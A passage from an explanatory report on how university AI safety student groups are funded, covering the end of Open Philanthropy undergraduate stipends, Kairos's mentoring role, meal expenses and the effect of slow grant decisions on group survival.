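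However, some of Pathfinder's growth came from the transfer. In autumn 2024, an organizer who wanted money but no mentor would have applied to Open Philanthropy and would not have appeared in Kairos's figures. A year later, Kairos was the main source of both money and mentors, so its program could grow even if the number of groups stayed the same.

Interest in AI safety was also rising quickly. Many applicants to Kairos's programs mentioned recent events such as the arrival of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. Kairos says that many of the extra applications were weak, but that the number of good ones rose too. A campus with more interested students is more likely to have one who will organize without pay, so the loss of stipends could have closed some groups while other students started new ones.

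Organizers were also getting more mentoring. In October 2024, two months before it announced the end of undergraduate stipends, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $886,285 to Kairos for advising, workshops, residencies and mentoring for AI safety groups, according to Longterm Wiki. That sum would have paid 109 to 141 undergraduates for ten hours a week over one academic year. Some groups may have gained more from the mentoring than they lost in pay.

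The growth makes it unlikely that the end of stipends closed a large share of AI safety groups, but it may still have closed a few a year, especially at universities where one student had relied on the money. Chin and Rodskog plan to close the gap at dozens of top universities by searching for founders, which suggests that willing students are now scarcer than grants.

### Losing stipends, losing expenses and waiting for money

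A lost stipend mainly affects the organizer. If each of the three undergraduates in the invented example cut back from ten hours a week to six after the stipends ended, the group would lose 360 hours over the year. That is more than twice the 150 hours the Christchurch organizer spent on an eight-week course. The group could drop a course or recruit more volunteers, but a group whose only organizer takes a paid job instead may close.

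Losing money for expenses would affect members first. The British Columbia founders spent most of their Open Philanthropy money on food, usually 10 to 13 Canadian dollars per person per meal. At that price, dinner for all 15 people throughout the seven-week technical course cost at most about 1,400 Canadian dollars. Few participants dropped out, and the instructor thought the food was probably the most important reason, according to *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*. Without the money, the course could still have run, but fewer people might have finished it, leaving fewer potential organizers. Funders have kept paying these expenses throughout, so there is little evidence of how many groups would survive without the money.

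A slow funding decision can harm a group even if the funder says yes. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy aimed to decide within six weeks, so a group that applied on September 1 might not have had an answer until October 13, after many introductory courses had started. Students can often work around a delay by postponing a retreat or holding cheaper events. The British Columbia founders held their first event before they knew how much funding they would get, so they made sandwiches at home, and more than 50 people came.
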